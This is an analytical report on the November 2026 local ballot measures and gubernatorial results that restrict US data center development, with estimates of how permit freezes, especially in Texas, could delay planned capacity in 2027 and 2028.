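Voters chose tighter limits in 40 of the 41 local measures that day, according to a tally from the election reference site Ballotpedia (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
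|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large sites only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, public votes on projects or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Opposed data centers in an advisory vote | 9 | Illinois (7), New Jersey, Ohio |
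| Rejected a rezoning or another step toward a data center | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
| Rejected extra review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Ohio had more than half of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, two more than Ballotpedia. Ballotpedia counts a ban with narrow exceptions as partial, which probably explains the difference. Another four towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 MW.

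Two other totals from the election are consistent with this one, although they appear to differ. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters favored limits in 46 of 47 measures. That is Ballotpedia's count for the year up to mid-November, which includes six votes held before 3 November, all of which went against data centers. CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), covers 3 November alone. CNBC described all 41 as restrictions on construction, but 13 of them would have favored data centers if they had passed.

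A third tally, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), lists 45 measures for the same day and also shows only one win for the industry. Redbud supplemented Ballotpedia's list with information from county election offices and local news, so it may have found a few small contests that Ballotpedia missed.

Some of the 40 wins changed no rules. Nine were advisory, and six kept existing rules by rejecting a change. Only 20 were bans or moratoriums, a small addition to The Information's list of more than 500. The results also overstate opposition to data centers in the average town, because many such measures reached the ballot by petition, and petitions are easier to organize where people are already angry.

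The November votes probably don't overstate opposition to data centers by much in Ohio. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the vote results to anger over utility costs and pollution, the same complaints raised in surveys earlier in the year.

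### A public vote on each project in Grove City

Issue 28 in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, can keep most data centers out without banning them. It requires voters to approve any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. It also sets standards for how a development affects the community, and the city can enforce them.

A project needs a public vote if it exceeds any of the three limits. For a data center, the electricity limit will nearly always trigger the vote, since it is less than half of New York's 50 MW threshold. Even a site cooled entirely by evaporation would have to draw about 50 MW around the clock to evaporate 500,000 gallons (1.9 million liters) a day. The other two limits matter more for warehouses and factories, which the measure also covers.

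A developer can still apply to build a data center in Grove City, but it must now also win a local election, which takes time and makes a loan harder to get. After the 2026 results, few developers would be confident of winning.

Voters in Janesville, Wisconsin, approved a similar requirement for a former General Motors site, where a data center that costs more than $450 million now needs a public vote. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 implies a cost of roughly $38 million per megawatt, including computers. At that rate, $450 million would pay for about 12 MW, so almost any AI data center on the site would need a vote.

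### The industry's wins in Harwood and Clarksville

Voters in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo, were the exception on 3 November, rejecting a city charter amendment by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent review of large projects, at least one public hearing, more public information and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

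The vote is weak evidence of support for data centers. The amendment would not have affected the data center that the developer Applied Digital was already building in Harwood, with Oracle as the intended user. Mayor Blake Hankey opposed the amendment because it would also have applied to other businesses and, he thought, cost too much for such a small city.

The project also drew the usual complaint about secrecy. In Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026), Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the amendment, said that Hankey signed a nondisclosure agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025 and that residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction began that September. Applied Digital replied that it holds far more public meetings than the law requires. The amendment's supporters blamed much of their defeat on a campaign against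 it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026).

Harwood was the only exception until 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is building there (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had approved the bonds in July, and opponents collected 425 signatures against each of two ordinances to force a public vote. Including those two results, voters had favored limits in 46 of 49 measures for the year.

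In bond deals of this kind, the city usually becomes the legal owner of the property and leases it to the company, whose rent repays the bonds. The $55 billion is therefore not city debt in the ordinary sense. City-owned property is usually exempt from property tax, so the company pays the city an agreed sum instead. McCauley notes that the vote was not directly about whether the data center would be built. Up to $50 billion of the bonds is for equipment and improvements, which is far more than the project's stated cost, perhaps to leave room for expansion and newer chips.

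Both towns already had a data center under construction. A vote against the industry could not have removed either one, and in Clarksville it might have disrupted the agreement on payments to the city. That may be why the industry won in these two towns and not in towns where residents could still block a project.

Two more votes are due in December. Hollis, Maine, decides on the 8th whether to adopt a 180-day moratorium on data centers of 2,500 square feet or more, a threshold low enough to include a small office's server building. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on the 15th on a measure that would prohibit data centers of 25 MW or more, in response to a proposal from the developer Stark Power. Mandan will be the better test of opinion in North Dakota because construction there hasn't started.

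### Edmond, Memphis and Boise

City councils still acted on data centers after the election, but mostly to continue work they had begun before it. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) describes four cities, but only Boise, Idaho, adopted a new moratorium. Its mayor proposed a halt to "mega data centers" on 6 November, and the council approved it four days later, with immediate effect. Boise had no applications for such data centers, so the moratorium does not delay any projects for now.

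Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on 9 November to extend its moratorium to 30 June 2027. Until then the city won't accept applications for rezonings or building permits that would allow a data center to open, expand or operate.

Memphis, the home of Colossus 2, was much more divided. An 18-month moratorium failed in a 6–6 council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5 on 20 October. If the pause runs from that vote, it ends in early March 2027. The city's draft ordinance cites large data centers' need for electricity, generators, substations and cooling water, and their possible effects on traffic, noise and air quality. The council discussed permanent rules on 9 November but didn't vote on any.

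Marshalltown, Iowa, shows why such pauses often need extending. It adopted a four-month moratorium in August to write zoning rules for data centers. On 9 November, with about a month left, the council debated the rules for more than three hours and sent part of them back to the planning commission.

### Nine states with a governor who backs a pause

After the election, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause on new data centers. These states hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, 41% of the national pipeline, according to Thomas's analysis of Cleanview's project database, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (2026). Another 18% is in states whose winning candidates favor stricter terms, such as smaller tax breaks, but not a pause.

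Texas accounts for 88.4 GW of the 158.6 GW. State Representative Gina Hinojosa of Austin defeated Governor Greg Abbott there and is the first Democrat elected governor since 1990, according to the Associated Press report *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026), carried by Scripps News. Abbott conceded the same night, according to KXXV's *Rep. Hinojosa projected to beat incumbent Abbott in Texas governor race* (2026). Thomas, writing the day after the vote, also counts Amy Acton in Ohio and Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia among the incoming governors who want a pause.

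| State | Planned capacity | What the incoming governor promised |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | A moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents |
| Ohio | 21.9 GW | A "conditional moratorium" until data centers meet her terms |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | A pause on all new construction |

None of the three can do all of this alone. A governor can't repeal a tax break or rewrite zoning law without the legislature, and has no direct say over a county's building permits. But Abbott had already held up state air permits for weeks with a letter.

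Hinojosa will have less control over those agencies than Abbott had. The commissioners who run the state's environmental agency serve fixed terms, so at first she will be instructing people he appointed. She also wants laws that require union labor and forbid nondisclosure agreements, according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). Those laws would have to pass both the House, which Democrats won, and the Senate, where Republicans kept a 19–12 majority.

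In Ohio the governor appoints the head of the environmental agency, so Acton could probably slow air permits without a new law. She hasn't said whether she would use an executive order, and Republicans kept both chambers of the legislature. Her conditions for data centers include using union labor, paying their utility costs in full and supplying their own power. The power condition could conflict with a pause, because a developer that builds a gas plant to meet it needs an air permit.

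In Georgia, the Democrats' new 3–2 majority on the elected Public Service Commission may matter as much as the new governor. The commission sets the terms on which Georgia Power serves data centers, and it can make them stricter without the governor or the legislature. Bottoms can seek to delay state permits, but pausing "all new construction" would probably take a law, because some projects need no further state permit.

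In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so the federal moratorium bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez no longer faces Republican majorities. It is still unlikely to become law while President Trump can veto it.

### Why 2028 is exposed and 2027 mostly isn't

Barkin and colleagues estimated that, by the election, builders had started about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the largest states. These projects have many of their permits, and a governor who promises to pause new data centers has little reason to stop them. But some still need later permits, as the Nexus campus in Texas did for its second set of gas engines.

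Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 GW of new capacity for 2028, most of which hadn't started construction. They examined 13 states that account for 43.5 GW (70%) of it. Ten of the 13 were electing a governor. Of the 20 major-party nominees in those races, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted only stricter conditions. Each group was split about evenly between the parties.

Whether a state imposes conditions or stops issuing permits matters more to a developer than which party won. A developer can usually meet a condition by paying for a grid upgrade or changing its cooling system, but spending more won't help if the state has stopped issuing a permit the project needs.

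The forecast is ambitious because it is more than 60% above the 38 GW the same firm expected to open in 2027, and the extra sites need transformers, electricians and grid connections that were already scarce. If those shortages would have pushed many 2028 projects into 2029 anyway, a pause of a few months would add less delay than it appears to, or none.

### Thirty gigawatts or 159

Before the vote, Barkin and colleagues calculated that if a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, the winners' states would have roughly 30 GW of data center capacity due in 2028. Cleanview's figure of 158.6 GW is more than five times as large, but the two are compatible.

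Cleanview counts all planned capacity, including speculative projects, regardless of opening date, while SemiAnalysis counts only what it expects to open in 2028. Cleanview's percentages imply a national pipeline of about 387 GW, more than six times the capacity SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2028. The ratio is similar in Texas, where Cleanview lists 88.4 GW and SemiAnalysis forecasts about 18 GW. As shares of their own totals, the two estimates are close, at 41% for Cleanview and 48% for SemiAnalysis.

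The 30 GW figure was an upper bound. SemiAnalysis put the exposure at 5.7 GW if the less restrictive candidate won every race, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both candidates supported a pause. Hinojosa's win adds about 18 GW, for a total of nearly 24 GW, and Bottoms's win in Georgia would bring it closer to 30 GW.

The SemiAnalysis figure is the better guide to construction in 2028, though neither figure is a forecast of delays. Cleanview's is more useful for estimating how many developers may face new rules in later years.

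### How long Texas could stop

Texas's freeze on environmental permits was still in force when Barkin and colleagues wrote on 1 November. They expected Abbott, if re-elected, to reopen permitting around 10 December, when the grid operator ERCOT was due to file its audit of data centers. They thought a win for Hinojosa could prolong the freeze until the legislature acted. The regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027, and new laws would take effect in late summer, so developers might have gone eight months to a year without permits.

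Three days later, Foxhall (2026) described a similar prospect in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*. But Abbott let permitting resume in mid-November, after a pause of about eight weeks. This makes the longest delay less likely, because Hinojosa would have to impose a new freeze rather than keep the old one. She takes office in January, about a week after the session opens.

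| What happens to state environmental permits | When they stop | Months lost in all |
|---|---|---|
| No new freeze | 21 September to mid-November 2026 | About 2 |
| New freeze until the session ends | Also mid-January to 31 May 2027 | About 6 |
| New freeze until new laws take effect | Also mid-January to about 1 September 2027 | About 9 |
| Freeze never lifted in November (the earlier worst case) | 21 September 2026 to late summer 2027 | Close to 12 |

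The freeze could last longer than nine months. The Texas Legislature normally meets only every second year, so if the Republican Senate and Hinojosa can't agree by 31 May, she will have to call a special session, give up on a new law or leave the freeze in place. Both sides have reasons to settle, because the Senate can offer her the protections she campaigned on and she can offer the industry a date for the freeze to end.

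The pause on grid connections could last longer than the pause on permits, because Abbott imposed it earlier, on 3 August. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT had aimed since August to finish the audit by December, and that the pause could affect its long-term demand forecast. If Abbott reopens the queue as soon as ERCOT files its report, the pause will have lasted about four months. If he leaves the decision to Hinojosa, it will have lasted about ten months if she waits for the end of the session, or 13 if she waits for new laws to take effect.

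BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated in August that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centers and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That capacity is almost three times what SemiAnalysis expects Texas to add in 2028, so much of it must be planned for later years or belong to projects that may never open.

By a rough calculation, a new permit freeze in Texas from mid-January to 31 May could push about 6.5 GW from 2028 into 2029, roughly a tenth of the national total for 2028. This assumes that the 18 GW due in Texas in 2028 would open evenly through the year and that the freeze would delay every project by its full length. A freeze lasting until September would push back about 11 GW. By comparison, SemiAnalysis estimated in September that local restrictions across the whole country would delay only 1.5 GW, and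 its October audit raised that to about 2.3 GW.

The actual delay should be shorter, because many developers don't need a new permit in those months. By mid-November they had permits for 24 GW of on-site gas plants and hadn't started building most of them. They also have about two months between the restart and the inauguration to get more permits, and a new governor would find it much harder to cancel a permit than to withhold one. The projects most at risk are those that need their first air permit between January and the summer of 2027 and have promised a tenant computing power in early 2028.
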